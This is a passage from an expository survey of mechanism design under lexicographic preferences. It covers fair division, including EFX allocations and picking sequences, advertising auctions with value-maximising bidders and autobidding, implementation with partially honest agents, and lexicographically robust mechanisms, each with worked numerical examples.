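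Chakrabarty and Swamy apply this to a rule they call MaxMatch, the classic Boston mechanism with one fixed priority order. For every *k*, the number of people who get one of their top *k* objects is at least half the maximum possible under any assignment. Under random serial dictatorship and the serial rule, this number can fall below the maximum by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of people.

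The drawback shows up when we apply MaxMatch to persons 1, 2 and 3 from the first example, with the priority order 2, 1, 3. If person 1 is truthful, person 2 gets a, person 3 gets b, and person 1 gets c. If person 1 reports b, a, c, they get b. Suppose ε is 1%, split into 0.6% for first choices, 0.3% for second and 0.1% for third. The draw picks each person a third of the time, so lying lowers person 1's chance of a by 0.1 percentage points and raises their chance of b by 99.1. Someone who follows the downward rule tells the truth, but anyone who values b at more than 1/991 of the value of a should lie.

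The serial rule and this version of MaxMatch are both strategyproof under the downward rule, but *r* is 3/4 for the serial rule and at most about 0.001 for this version of MaxMatch. Students need to know *r* to decide whether to report their true ranking.

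## Dividing several indivisible goods

Heirs who divide an estate may each get several goods, whereas a housing office gives each student one room. A rule for dividing the estate therefore has to account for how each heir compares bundles (sets of goods). An heir with lexicographic preferences ranks the goods and prefers any bundle with the best good to any bundle without it. If both bundles contain the best good, or neither does, the heir compares them by the second-best good, and so on. Hosseini, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations under Lexicographic Preferences*, describe an heir who wants the house above all, perhaps for sentimental reasons, and considers the car only when both divisions give them the house or neither does.

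Each good is a level with two values, present or absent, so assigning each good a number and adding them up can reproduce the ranking of bundles. For goods a, b, c and d, ranked in that order, the values 8, 4, 2 and 1 work because each good is worth more than all the goods below it together. The sixteen bundles get the totals 0 to 15, and the heir always prefers the higher total. Lexicographic preferences over bundles are therefore a special case of additive values, where a bundle is worth the sum of its goods' values.

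Other numbers represent the same ranking of bundles. With values of 1.08, 1, 0.04 and 0.02, a is still worth more than the other three goods together, although it is worth only slightly more than b. The choice among such numbers affects only the comparison of lotteries.

### Envy up to any good

If two people want the same single good, whoever doesn't get it envies the other. People with lexicographic preferences can avoid envy completely only if each has a different favorite good and receives it, because anyone whose favorite is in another person's bundle prefers that bundle.

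Two weaker standards allow some envy. An allocation is envy-free up to one good if, whenever one person envies another, removing some good from the envied bundle would end the envy. It is envy-free up to any good, or EFX, if removing any good from that bundle, even the least valuable, would end the envy. Suppose Ann and Bob both rank a above b and b above c. If Ann gets a and c and Bob gets b, removing a ends Bob's envy but removing c does not, so the allocation meets only the first standard. If Ann gets a and Bob gets b and c, the allocation meets both.

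Hosseini and colleagues prove that, under lexicographic preferences, an allocation is EFX exactly when every envied person holds only one good. Bob envies Ann if she holds his favorite of all the goods the two of them have. If she also holds another good, he still envies her after it is removed. If his favorite is all she holds, removing it ends his envy.

### Picking in turns

This result leads to a simple procedure. In the first phase, everyone picks their favorite remaining good, one after another in a fixed order. In the second phase, only the people whom nobody envies pick from what is left, in any order. Here is a case with three people and five goods, where Ann picks first, Bob second and Carol third:

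| | Ranking, best first | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | a, b, c, d, e | a | none |
| Bob | a, c, b, e, d | c | e |
| Carol | b, a, d, c, e | b | d |

After the first phase, Bob envies Ann. Nobody envies Bob or Carol, so they split d and e, each taking the one they like better.

The second phase creates no new envy, because everyone chose their first pick over the leftover goods, which were still available at the time. At least one person can always take the leftovers, since nobody envies the last person to pick in the first phase.

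The result is also Pareto efficient. Suppose another division made someone better off and nobody worse off, and consider the first good picked that it gives to a different person. Whoever loses that good must get one they like better in return. But every good they like better was taken in an earlier pick, and the new division leaves those picks unchanged, so no such division exists.

Conversely, every efficient division comes from some picking sequence. At least one person must hold their favorite good, since otherwise some group could trade favorites in a circle and all gain. We let that person pick first and repeat the reasoning for the remaining goods. Hosseini and colleagues show that if the division is also EFX, we can reorder the sequence so that everyone picks once before anyone picks again. The two-phase procedure can therefore produce every division that is both EFX and efficient.

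The picking order matters a great deal. If Bob picks first, Ann second and Carol third, Bob takes a, Ann takes b and Carol takes d. Ann envies Bob, and Carol envies both, so Carol gets c and e as well. She still envies the other two, although she has three goods and they have one each.

That allocation is fair only if all three have lexicographic preferences. Suppose Ann values a, b, c, d and e at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Her own good, b, is worth 4 to her, and Carol's three goods are worth 6. Ann would still envy Carol without e, since the other two goods are worth 5, so the allocation is not EFX.

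Rank-maximality, a stricter idea of efficiency, can conflict with EFX even under lexicographic preferences. A rank-maximal allocation gives as many people as possible their favorite good, then as many as possible their second favorite, and so on. If Ann ranks the goods a, b, c and Bob ranks them a, c, b, a rank-maximal allocation gives b to Ann, c to Bob and a to either of them. Whoever doesn't get a envies the other, and would still do so if the other had only a, so the allocation is not EFX. Hosseini and colleagues prove that deciding whether some allocation is both rank-maximal and EFX is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

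### Rules that nobody can manipulate

The second phase gives people a reason to lie. In the table above, Carol gets b and d if she reports truthfully. If she reports c, b, a, d, e instead, she still picks b, because c has already gone to Bob. But according to her report she now envies Bob, so he cannot pick again. Ann cannot either, because Bob envies her. Carol therefore takes both d and e.

One version of the procedure removes the opportunity to gain by misreporting, because it gives all the leftovers to the last person in the order, whatever people report. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, under lexicographic preferences, only rules of this kind are EFX, efficient, strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral. Non-bossy means that nobody can change what others get without changing their own share, and neutral means that the names of the goods do not matter. The shares can be very unequal, since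 with three people and a hundred goods the last person gets 98. The problem is worse for general additive values, where no strategyproof rule guarantees even envy-freeness up to one good between two people.

Without the EFX requirement, the designer can choose from more rules. In a serial dictatorship with quotas, each person chooses once, in a fixed order, and takes as many goods as their quota allows. *Multiple Assignment Problems under Lexicographic Preferences* (Hosseini and Larson, 2019) shows that under lexicographic preferences and a mild efficiency condition, serial dictatorships with quotas are the only strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral rules. The designer could base quotas on seniority, for example, or give larger quotas to people who choose later.

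Lexicographic preferences make every quota system efficient. Suppose Ann picks one good and Bob then gets the other two. If Ann likes a best but would rather have b and c together, and Bob would rather have a, both gain by swapping. If Ann's preferences were lexicographic, she would refuse this trade. Hosseini and Larson note that for more general preferences, designers have had to either give everyone equal quotas or limit everyone except the first person to one good.

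A fixed order favors whoever comes first, so Hosseini and Larson also draw the order at random. The resulting rule is strategyproof, efficient after the draw and envy-free for any numbers of people and goods and any quotas. They compare lotteries by applying the downward rule to the chances of getting each individual good. The probabilistic serial rule is much easier to manipulate when each person can receive several goods. Even under lexicographic preferences, the share of cases in which someone can gain by lying rises quickly toward one as the number of goods grows beyond the number of people.

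### Ties between goods, and chores

People often don't care which of two similar goods they get. In *Almost Envy-Freeness under Weakly Lexicographic Preferences*, Hosseini, Mammadov and Was (2024) put such goods in the same class. They compare bundles by the number of goods from the best class, then, if those numbers are equal, from the second-best class, and so on. If a comes first, b and c tie for second and d comes last, a person prefers {a, d}, which scores (1, 0, 1), to {b, c, d}, which scores (0, 2, 1).

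With ties, an envied person can hold more than one good in an EFX allocation. If Ann gets two of three equally good items and Bob gets the third, Bob envies Ann, but removing either of her items would end his envy.

Ties also make it harder to check whether an envy-free allocation exists. The problem is NP-complete even if each person sorts the goods into only two classes, whereas without ties we only have to check whether everyone has a different favorite.

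When people can be indifferent between goods, picking sequences can produce inefficient allocations. If Ann is indifferent between a and b and takes a, Bob may be left with b although he prefers a. The 2024 algorithm avoids this by letting earlier pickers swap a good for one they like at least as much, which frees the original good for someone else. It always finds an allocation that is both EFX and efficient, and it runs in polynomial time.

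For chores, a person with strict lexicographic preferences first wants to avoid the worst chore, then the second-worst, and so on. An allocation is EFX if removing any chore from an envious person's own bundle ends their envy. By the same reasoning as for goods, this holds exactly when every envious person has only one chore. Without ties, such an allocation always exists. With ties, the 2024 paper proves only that there is an efficient allocation that is envy-free up to one chore.

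Chores are even harder to divide under general additive values. *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) gives examples with no EFX allocation for every number of people from four up, and leaves the case of three people open.

### Fair before and after the draw

Two people who want the same good can toss a coin for it. The toss is fair in advance because they have equal chances, and the result is EFX because the winner has only one good. Giving a whole estate to one heir drawn at random is also fair in advance, but the result is very unfair. Researchers therefore look for lotteries that are envy-free in advance and produce only allocations that are fair afterwards.

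Whether a lottery is fair in advance depends on how people compare lotteries over bundles. Kavitha, Panchapakesan and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings*, examine a rule in which people each pick one good in random order and the last person takes the rest. This is a quota rule, so it is envy-free under the downward rule. But they give an example with six people in which it is far from envy-free in expected value. Person 1 gets a with probability 0.4 and b with probability 0.2, while person 2 gets b with probability 0.8 and never gets a. Person 1 values a slightly more than b, and everything else at almost nothing. To person 1, their own share is worth about 0.6 and person 2's about 0.8, so person 1 envies person 2.

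Kavitha and colleagues first tried the most demanding comparison, stochastic dominance. It requires each person's total chance of getting their best *k* goods to be at least as high as anyone else's total for the same goods, for every *k*. They prove that no lottery over EFX allocations meets this standard for the following three people and four goods:

- Ann ranks them a, c, d, b.
- Bob ranks them a, b, d, c.
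- Carol ranks them b, c, d, a.

Only four allocations are EFX, and the standard leaves only one possible set of probabilities for them:

| | Ann | Bob | Carol | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c, d | 1/6 |
| 2 | a | c, d | b | 1/3 |
| 3 | c | a | b, d | 1/6 |
| 4 | c, d | a | b | 1/3 |

When *k* is 4, everyone must have the same expected number of goods, so each person must get the pair with probability 1/3. Ann and Bob both rank a first, so each must get it with probability 1/2. These two conditions determine the probabilities in the table. But Bob's total chance of getting a or b is then 2/3, while Carol's is 5/6.

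The proof depends on allowing for people who care how many goods they get, which people with lexicographic preferences never do. If we draw one of the four allocations with equal probability, nobody with lexicographic preferences envies anyone in expected value, whichever numbers represent their ranking. Bob comes closest to envy, when he values a and b almost equally and the rest at almost nothing. His share and Carol's are then each worth about 0.75 to him.

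For their positive results, Kavitha and colleagues compare lotteries by expected additive value, using values consistent with a lexicographic ranking. Their lottery produces only allocations that are EFX and efficient. Before the draw, each person's expected value for their own share is at least 9/10 of their expected value for anyone else's. People eat shares of the goods, as in the probabilistic serial rule, but stop when their shares add up to one good. A draw then turns these shares into one good per person, and the remaining goods go to people whom nobody envies.

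A second version stops slightly earlier, so that the draw always leaves one person with nothing, and that person takes all the leftovers. With *n* people, this version guarantees a fraction of 1 − 2/(*n* + 1), which is better than 9/10 if *n* is greater than 19.

In *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair Division via Subsidies* (October 2026), Panchapakesan and Vaish remove the gap for three people. They also compare lotteries by expected additive value, and prove that for any three people with lexicographic preferences, there is a lottery that is exactly envy-free in advance and always produces an EFX and efficient allocation.

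The proof uses payments, although the final lottery doesn't. Panchapakesan and Vaish show that the lottery exists if, however we rescale each person's values, some EFX and efficient allocation becomes envy-free with suitable payments. If the lottery did not exist, we could put positive weights on the comparisons between people so that the weighted total of envy was positive in every EFX and efficient allocation. They split these weights into a multiplier for each person's values and a flow in which as much enters each person as leaves. After we rescale the values by these multipliers, some EFX and efficient allocation is envy-free with payments. When we add up its comparisons along the flow, the payments cancel and the weighted total of envy is at most zero, which contradicts the assumption.

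We still need to find such an allocation for three people. Payments can remove all envy if and only if no reassignment of the same bundles raises the total value. If all three people have different favorite goods, each gets their favorite and any one of them also gets the rest. If two people share the favorite a and the third prefers b, we make three bundles (a alone, b alone, and everything else) and assign them to maximize the total value. If all three prefer a, we do the same, with b as one person's second choice.

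This method can fail for four people. Panchapakesan and Vaish give an example with five goods in which payments cannot make any EFX allocation envy-free, although a suitable lottery exists. For more than three people, the best general guarantee is therefore still the one Kavitha and colleagues proved.

The three-person result also does not extend to all additive values. According to Panchapakesan and Vaish, Haris Aziz proved in 2026 that such a lottery does not always exist for three people. Aziz also proved that one always exists for two people under a weaker form of EFX, which considers removing only goods that the envious person values.

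### EFX for general additive values

For general additive values, Chaudhury, Garg and Mehlhorn proved that an EFX allocation always exists for three people. Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski (2026), in *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX*, describe the question as open for four or more, apart from special cases such as four people with at most nine goods. Epoch AI's *Existence of EFX Allocations* lists finding a counterexample as an unsolved problem, and takes the fact that EFX allocations can fail to exist for chores as some evidence that there might be one. For any number of people, *Complete 0.6477-EFX Allocations in Strongly Polynomial Time* (2026) guarantees an allocation in which everyone values their own bundle at no less than 0.6477 times any other bundle with any one good removed.

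Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It's an Unfair World* reported on 2 December 2026 that EFX cannot always be achieved. The known counterexamples for goods involve values that are not additive. *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues, 30 November 2026) lists one with three people and eight goods, in which an extra good is worth less to someone who already has more, but none with additive values.

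Even when EFX allocations exist, all of them may be wasteful. Mahabadi and colleagues give an example with four people and eight goods, all of which everyone values. Two large goods, x and y, are worth 6 or 7 to each person, and six small ones are worth 1 to 3 each. In every EFX allocation, x and y go to different people, who get nothing else. In one of them, person 1 gets x, person 2 gets y, and persons 3 and 4 get three small goods each. Person 2 could give up y, worth 7 to them, for three small goods worth 8 in total. Person 3 would then take y and keep one small good, and person 4 would swap two small goods for one that they value as much as both together. Nobody loses and person 2 gains, but the new allocation is not EFX, because person 4 would envy person 3 even if person 3 did not have the small good. Under lexicographic preferences, person 2 would refuse this trade, because they rank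 y first and would not give it up for any number of smaller goods.

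## Designing payments and using lexicographic tie-breaking

The rules for assigning rooms and dividing estates don't use money. Auctions do, and whether a payment rule gives people a reason to lie depends on whether they trade money off against goods or rank one strictly ahead of the other.

Auction theorists usually assume that bidders maximise profit, meaning the value of what they win minus what they pay. In *GSP*, Wilkens, Cavallo and Niazadeh (2017) argue that many advertisers are value maximisers instead. A value maximiser ranks outcomes lexicographically, first by whether the price stays within a limit, then by value, and finally by price, with lower prices preferred.

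### Two advertising slots

Suppose a search page has two advertising slots. The top one brings 100 clicks a day and the lower one 80. A click is worth 10 euros to Ann, 8 to Bob and 2 to Carol. Google introduced the generalised second-price auction, or GSP, for such pages in 2002. In its simplest form, the highest bidder gets the top slot, the next-highest gets the lower one, and each winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept their slot. If all three bid truthfully, Ann pays 8 euros per click and Bob pays 2.

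Ann could also bid between 2 and 8, which would get her the lower slot:

| Ann's slot | Clicks | Price per click | Value | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 8 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Lower | 80 | 2 | 800 | 640 |

Ann should lie if she maximises profit, but if she maximises value she should tell the truth, because the top slot brings more clicks at a price within her limit. Bob and Carol also have no reason to lie if they maximise value, because Bob would have to pay 10 per click for the top slot and Carol 8 for the lower one, and both prices are above their limits.

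The standard auction for profit maximisers is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, which charges each winner for the loss they cause the others. Without Ann, Bob would get 20 more clicks, worth 160 euros to him, and Carol would get 80 clicks, also worth 160. Ann therefore pays 320 euros, or 3.20 per click, and makes a profit of 680. In the lower slot her profit would be 640, so she bids her true value. But if Bob maximises value, he should bid more than 10. He then gets the top slot for 3.60 per click, well within his limit.

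### How the tie-breaker sets the price

Wilkens and colleagues prove that an auction is truthful for value maximisers exactly when a higher bid never brings fewer clicks and each winner pays the lowest bid that would bring the same number. (They set aside exact ties between bids.) We can see why from the price of the top slot:

1. The price must be at least 8. If it were lower, someone who valued a click at slightly less than 8 would overbid to get the slot.
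2. Every bid that wins the slot must lead to the same price. Otherwise bidders would choose whichever winning bid was cheapest.
3. The price can't be above 8, because someone who values a click at slightly more than 8 wins the slot and must be able to afford it.

The second step is the only one that uses the preference for a lower price. Fadaei and Bichler (2016), in *Truthfulness with Value-Maximizing Bidders*, study bidders who don't have this preference, such as a local telecom company that bids for radio spectrum with an allowance from its parent company. When only one item is for sale, these bidders bid truthfully even if winners pay their full bid, because a lower bid can only lose them the item. Fadaei and Bichler also claim that no other payment rule is truthful, but their argument relies on a bidder whose value equals the price. Apart from such ties, any price between the lowest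 winning bid and the winner's own bid is truthful. If bidders also prefer a lower price, even only as a tie-breaker, the lowest winning bid is the only truthful price.

With several items, it is harder to get value maximisers to bid truthfully. Suppose a seller has two identical units. Ann would pay 10 for one unit and 11 for two, and Bob would pay 10 for one. The seller earns the most, 20, by selling one unit to each. But if Ann says that she has no use for a single unit, the seller earns the most by selling her both for 11. A profit maximiser might accept one unit at a discount, but if Ann maximises value, no discount makes up for the lost unit. Fadaei and Bichler prove that, with *n* bidders, no truthful auction without randomness can guarantee more than 1/*n* of the maximum revenue. Selling everything as one bundle guarantees that much.

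A lottery improves on this. In Fadaei and Bichler's method for two bidders and two units, the auctioneer gives each bidder one unit with probability *q*, and otherwise gives both units to the bidder who values the pair more. *q* is Bob's value for one unit divided by Ann's value for two, or 10/11. Ann can't change *q* by hiding her interest in a single unit, so she has no reason to hide it. The expected revenue is about 19.2, and the method always raises at least three quarters of the maximum.

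### Advertisers who require a return

Advertisers often require a minimum return, meaning profit divided by price. An advertiser who values a click at 10 euros and requires a return of 100% will pay at most 5 euros. Wilkens and colleagues show that in an auction without randomness that is truthful for value maximisers, this bidder should bid 5 euros, so the auctioneer doesn't need to know the required return.

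A required return can make a profit maximiser behave like a value maximiser. In an example from Wilkens and colleagues, one outcome is worth 10 and another is worth 1. Even if the lesser outcome is free, a profit maximiser prefers the better one at any price below 9. A required return of 1 rules out prices above 5, so this bidder takes the better outcome whenever its price meets the requirement. The effect is weaker when the outcomes are similar. With slots of 100 and 80 clicks, Ann's required return must be at least 4 to ensure that she prefers the higher slot whenever its price meets her requirement.

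Wilkens and colleagues applied this reasoning to more than 100,000 auctions on Yahoo's homepage. In 80% of the auctions, no bidder could gain by lying if every bidder required a return of 1. With a required return close to 2, this was true of nearly all the auctions. The data covered part of a single day, and the researchers assumed the required returns instead of measuring them. The result therefore shows how strict advertisers would have to be for GSP to be truthful, but we still need evidence that they are that strict.

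### When the limit applies on average

So far the limit has applied to each price separately, but it may instead apply to the expected payment. Someone willing to pay up to 4 euros for an item would then also pay up to 1.20 euros for a 30% chance of it, which gives sellers a reason to offer lotteries.

Suppose a seller has an item for each of two buyers, who both value it at 10 euros. Ann can pay up to 8 and still earn her required return, and Bob can pay up to 4 and still earn his, but the seller doesn't know which buyer is which. A price of 4 raises 8 euros in total, and so does a price of 8, which only Ann will pay. If both buyers maximise profit within their limits, the seller can do better by offering a choice between the item for 8 and a 30% chance of it for 1.20. Ann expects a profit of 2 from the item and 1.80 from the lottery, so she buys the item. Only the lottery meets Bob's required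 return, so he buys that, and the seller collects 9.20.

*Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders* (Zhuang, Yu et al., 2026) studies profit maximisers of this kind, whose values and required returns are private. The paper proves that in any truthful auction the chances of winning determine all the payments. When a seller faces a single buyer whose value is public, the best price schedule offers a small chance of winning for free and charges a constant rate for any further chance.

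A seller can extract even more from value maximisers. Suppose the seller offers a choice between the item for 8 euros and a 99% chance of it for 3.96. Ann buys the item, because for her an extra 1% chance of winning comes before any saving. Bob buys the lottery, and the seller collects 11.96 euros from the two, who could pay at most 12. For Ann, as under the downward rule, any difference in probability outweighs everything on the level below, so a seller who knows this can charge her 4.04 euros for one percentage point.

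Online advertisers increasingly leave their bidding to software, which maximises total value while keeping total payments within a limit across many auctions. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* that such software should often bid more than an item is worth. Suppose Ann's software takes part in two second-price auctions for items worth 10 euros each, and the highest rival bids are 4 and 14 euros. Bidding 10 euros wins only the first item. Bidding 15 euros wins both for 18 euros, which is less than their total value of 20. The 6 euros saved on the first item cover the loss of 4 on the second.

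If the second rival bid is 17, both items would cost 21, which is too much. But Ann could afford a 6/7 chance of the second item, since her expected payment and the expected value of her items would both be about 18.57. Her software can get this chance by bidding 17 if the auctioneer breaks the tie with a suitable lottery. Without such a lottery, it has to leave part of its allowance unused. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (2023) describes a similar problem with budgets. A bidder who scales all its bids together may jump from winning nothing to winning everything and overspending, whereas a randomised auction lets it win fractions. According to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024), when *n* bidders have both budgets and required returns, the best randomised allocation can be worth *n* times as much as the best deterministic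 one.

Because each bidder's payments depend on the others' bids, the programs also have to settle into an equilibrium. Dütting, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping*, prove that one always exists under both GSP and VCG if each program multiplies all its values by a single number. This holds even if a retailer advertises several products on the same page. They also show that the items' total value to the bidders in equilibrium is at least half the maximum, because total value plus total payments is at least the maximum and payments can't exceed value.

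However, finding an equilibrium may be hard. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (Hansen, Li and Nie, 2026) shows that even an approximate equilibrium of a single GSP auction is as hard to compute as a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, which no known method can find quickly in all large games. The programs also may not reach an equilibrium by trial and error. Anagnostides and colleagues find that if programs raise their bids when they have allowance left and lower them when they overspend, the bids can move chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing exponentially.

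Advertisers may also gain by misreporting their limits to the software. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) finds that first- and second-price auctions need extra conditions to prevent this, such as two advertisers valuing the available searches in similar ways. If the same reports can lead to several equilibria, it is unclear which outcomes an advertiser should compare. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) suggests comparing either the worst or the best outcomes that each report can lead to. By both standards, a second-price auction is truthful for two advertisers whose programs multiply all their bids by the same factor.

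### People who lie only if it pays

A price on a lower level can determine which auction is truthful. A preference for honesty can have a similar effect, even if it matters only when lying brings no gain.

Suppose a will leaves a painting to whichever of three heirs cared for the deceased. Ann, Bob and Carol all know that it was Ann, but the executor doesn't, and each heir wants the painting. The executor wants a mechanism in which every Nash equilibrium gives the painting to the right heir. Economists call this implementing the rule.

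If the heirs care only about who gets the painting, this is impossible. They have the same preferences no matter who the carer was, so any mechanism has the same equilibria in all three cases. The rule fails a condition called Maskin monotonicity, which requires that if a rule selects an outcome in one situation, and that outcome has not dropped below any alternative in anyone's ranking in another situation, the rule selects it there too.

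In 2012, Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen studied people who are partially honest, meaning that they prefer to tell the truth unless a lie gets them a better outcome. *Single-peaked domains with designer uncertainty* (2021) reports that Dutta and Sen showed one such person can be enough to implement rules that violate Maskin monotonicity. The rules must still satisfy no veto power, a condition under which an outcome must be selected if everyone, with at most one exception, ranks it first. The will satisfies this condition because no two heirs have the same favourite outcome.

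A mechanism of this type works for the heirs. Each heir names a carer and writes down a whole number. If at least two heirs name the same person, that person gets the painting. If all three name different people, the heir with the highest number gets it. We can check every possible set of reports:

1. If all three name Ann, no heir can change the result alone, so this is an equilibrium.
2. If exactly two heirs name the same person, at least one of the two is not that person. This heir can name someone whom nobody else has named, write the highest number and get the painting, so this is not an equilibrium.
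3. If all three name different people, an heir without the highest number can write a higher one, so this is not an equilibrium either.
4. If all three name Bob, again no heir can change the result alone. But a partially honest heir would rather name Ann, because the truth costs nothing here. This is therefore not an equilibrium if at least one heir is partially honest.

Without partial honesty, the heirs could also settle on Bob or Carol. *Reasoning about Social Choice Functions* (2011) gives a two-person example of the same problem, where a mechanism has an honest equilibrium and another with the wrong outcome. One partially honest heir removes the wrong equilibria, and the executor doesn't need to know which heir it is.

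The mechanism requires little honesty, but its other assumptions are strong. If the only honest heir is even slightly afraid of offending Bob, and this fear enters the first level of the heir's preferences, it is again an equilibrium for all three to name Bob. The contest over the highest number is also artificial. It never takes place in equilibrium, and it rules out bad equilibria only because there is no largest number to write.

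Another objection is that people are not honest in this all-or-nothing way. *Conditions for Stability in Strategic Matching* (2021) argues that experiments suggest a more nuanced attitude to honesty, and contrasts partial honesty with minimal dishonesty, where people lie no more than they need to. It also shows that in some matching mechanisms, partially honest people can still reach an equilibrium whose matches are unstable under their true preferences.

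In an experiment published in 2013 by Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi, people rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers, except that a six paid nothing. About 35% reported a five, twice as many as chance predicts. About 27% reported a four, also more than chance predicts, so some people seem to have lied without taking the full gain. About 6% reported a six. In 2019, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined data from 90 such experiments and found that people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

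Many people therefore give up money to be honest, which they would never do if honesty were strictly a second-level motive. This helps the executor, since anyone who gives up money to be honest should also be honest when it costs them nothing. But reporting a die roll in private is easier than contradicting two relatives, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about the heirs.

### A designer with ranked beliefs

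The designer of a mechanism can also have lexicographic preferences. Many designers don't know how likely different kinds of participants are, so theorists often assume that designers maximise their worst-case payoff. This maxmin rule can leave many mechanisms tied.

Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, breaks these ties with lexicographic beliefs, the ordered lists of probability distributions that Blume and colleagues used for games. A mechanism must be the best one under some list of beliefs about the participants' types, and Kambhampati defines three increasingly strict requirements for that list:

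- A mechanism is *robust* if the first belief contains only the types that are worst for the designer. This is equivalent to the maxmin rule.
- It is *perfectly robust* if, in addition, every type has positive probability somewhere in the list. This rules out weakly dominated mechanisms.
- It is *properly robust* if, in addition, types that are worse for the designer are infinitely more likely than types that are better. Such a mechanism is also best under leximin, which compares payoffs from the worst up.

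The smallest example has one seller and two possible types of buyer, low and high. A good of quality *q* costs *q*²/2 to make. It is worth *q* to the low type and 2*q* to the high type. The efficient quality, where value exceeds cost by the most, is 1 for the low type and 2 for the high type.

The low type is the worst case, and the seller can earn at most 0.50 from it, by selling quality 1 at a price of 1. The high type could buy this version too and gain 2 − 1 = 1, so the seller can charge the high type at most 2*q* − 1 for a version of quality *q*. The maxmin rule only requires the seller to earn at least 0.50 from the high type too, which is possible with any quality from 1 to 3. If the second belief puts probability one on the high type, the seller maximises 2*q* − 1 − *q*²/2. The best quality is 2, sold at a price of 3 for a profit of 1, so both types get the efficient quality.

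With three types, the order of the beliefs matters. Suppose a third type values quality at 3q. Each list of beliefs below starts with the low type, and each cell gives quality, price and profit:

| Order of beliefs | Low type | Middle type | High type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, high, middle | 1, 1, 0.50 | 1, 1, 0.50 | 3, 7, 2.50 |
| Low, middle, high | 1, 1, 0.50 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 6, 1.50 |

In the first row, the seller gives the middle type an inefficiently low quality so that it can charge the high type more. This mechanism is perfectly robust but not properly robust, because the beliefs that support it make the high type infinitely more likely than the middle type, even though the high type is better for the seller.

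Kambhampati's main theorem about sellers is that, for any finite number of types, exactly one mechanism is properly robust. It gives every type the efficient quality at the highest prices compatible with truthful choices. The proof starts with the lowest type and moves up. Once the seller has done as well as possible with the lower types, their versions and prices are fixed, so the seller does best with the next type by providing the efficient quality and charging as much as possible.

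This differs from the standard result for a seller who knows the probabilities. If the two types in the first example are equally likely, that seller offers only quality 2 at a price of 4 and earns 1 on average. The properly robust mechanism earns 0.75 on average, but also serves the low type. It is efficient because it treats low types as infinitely more likely, so it is not worth worsening their version to charge high types more. A seller with good sales data has little reason to hold such beliefs.

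In an auction for one item, the properly robust mechanisms are also efficient. The highest bidder wins, the auctioneer never withholds the item, and bidders who tie below the highest possible value have equal chances of winning. If the possible values are 1, 2 and 3, a bidder with value 3 who beats one with value 2 pays 2.50. As the gaps between possible values shrink, the payments approach those of a second-price auction.

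The result reverses for public goods. Suppose a firm can build a lamp for three neighbours at a cost of 1.50, and each neighbour values it at either 0 or 1. Building it is efficient if at least two of them value it at 1. But if the firm always builds the lamp when it is efficient, and all three value it at 1, any one of them can claim to value it at 0 and still get the lamp. The firm then can't charge anyone and loses 1.50.

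The only properly robust mechanism builds the lamp with probability 3/7 if two neighbours value it, and with certainty if all three do. In the first case the two each pay 3/7, and in the second all three each pay 4/7. The firm earns 3/14 in both cases. The mechanism is inefficient because the firm, unlike a seller or an auctioneer, doesn't automatically benefit when more people value the lamp. It has to build less often when only two people value the lamp so that it can charge all three when they all value it.

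The waste grows with the number of people. Kambhampati proves that, if the cost per person stays the same, the probability of building falls exponentially towards zero unless nearly everyone values the good. If the lamp costs 50 and 90 of 100 neighbours value it, building it is clearly efficient, but the probability that the firm builds it is less than 1 in 1,000.
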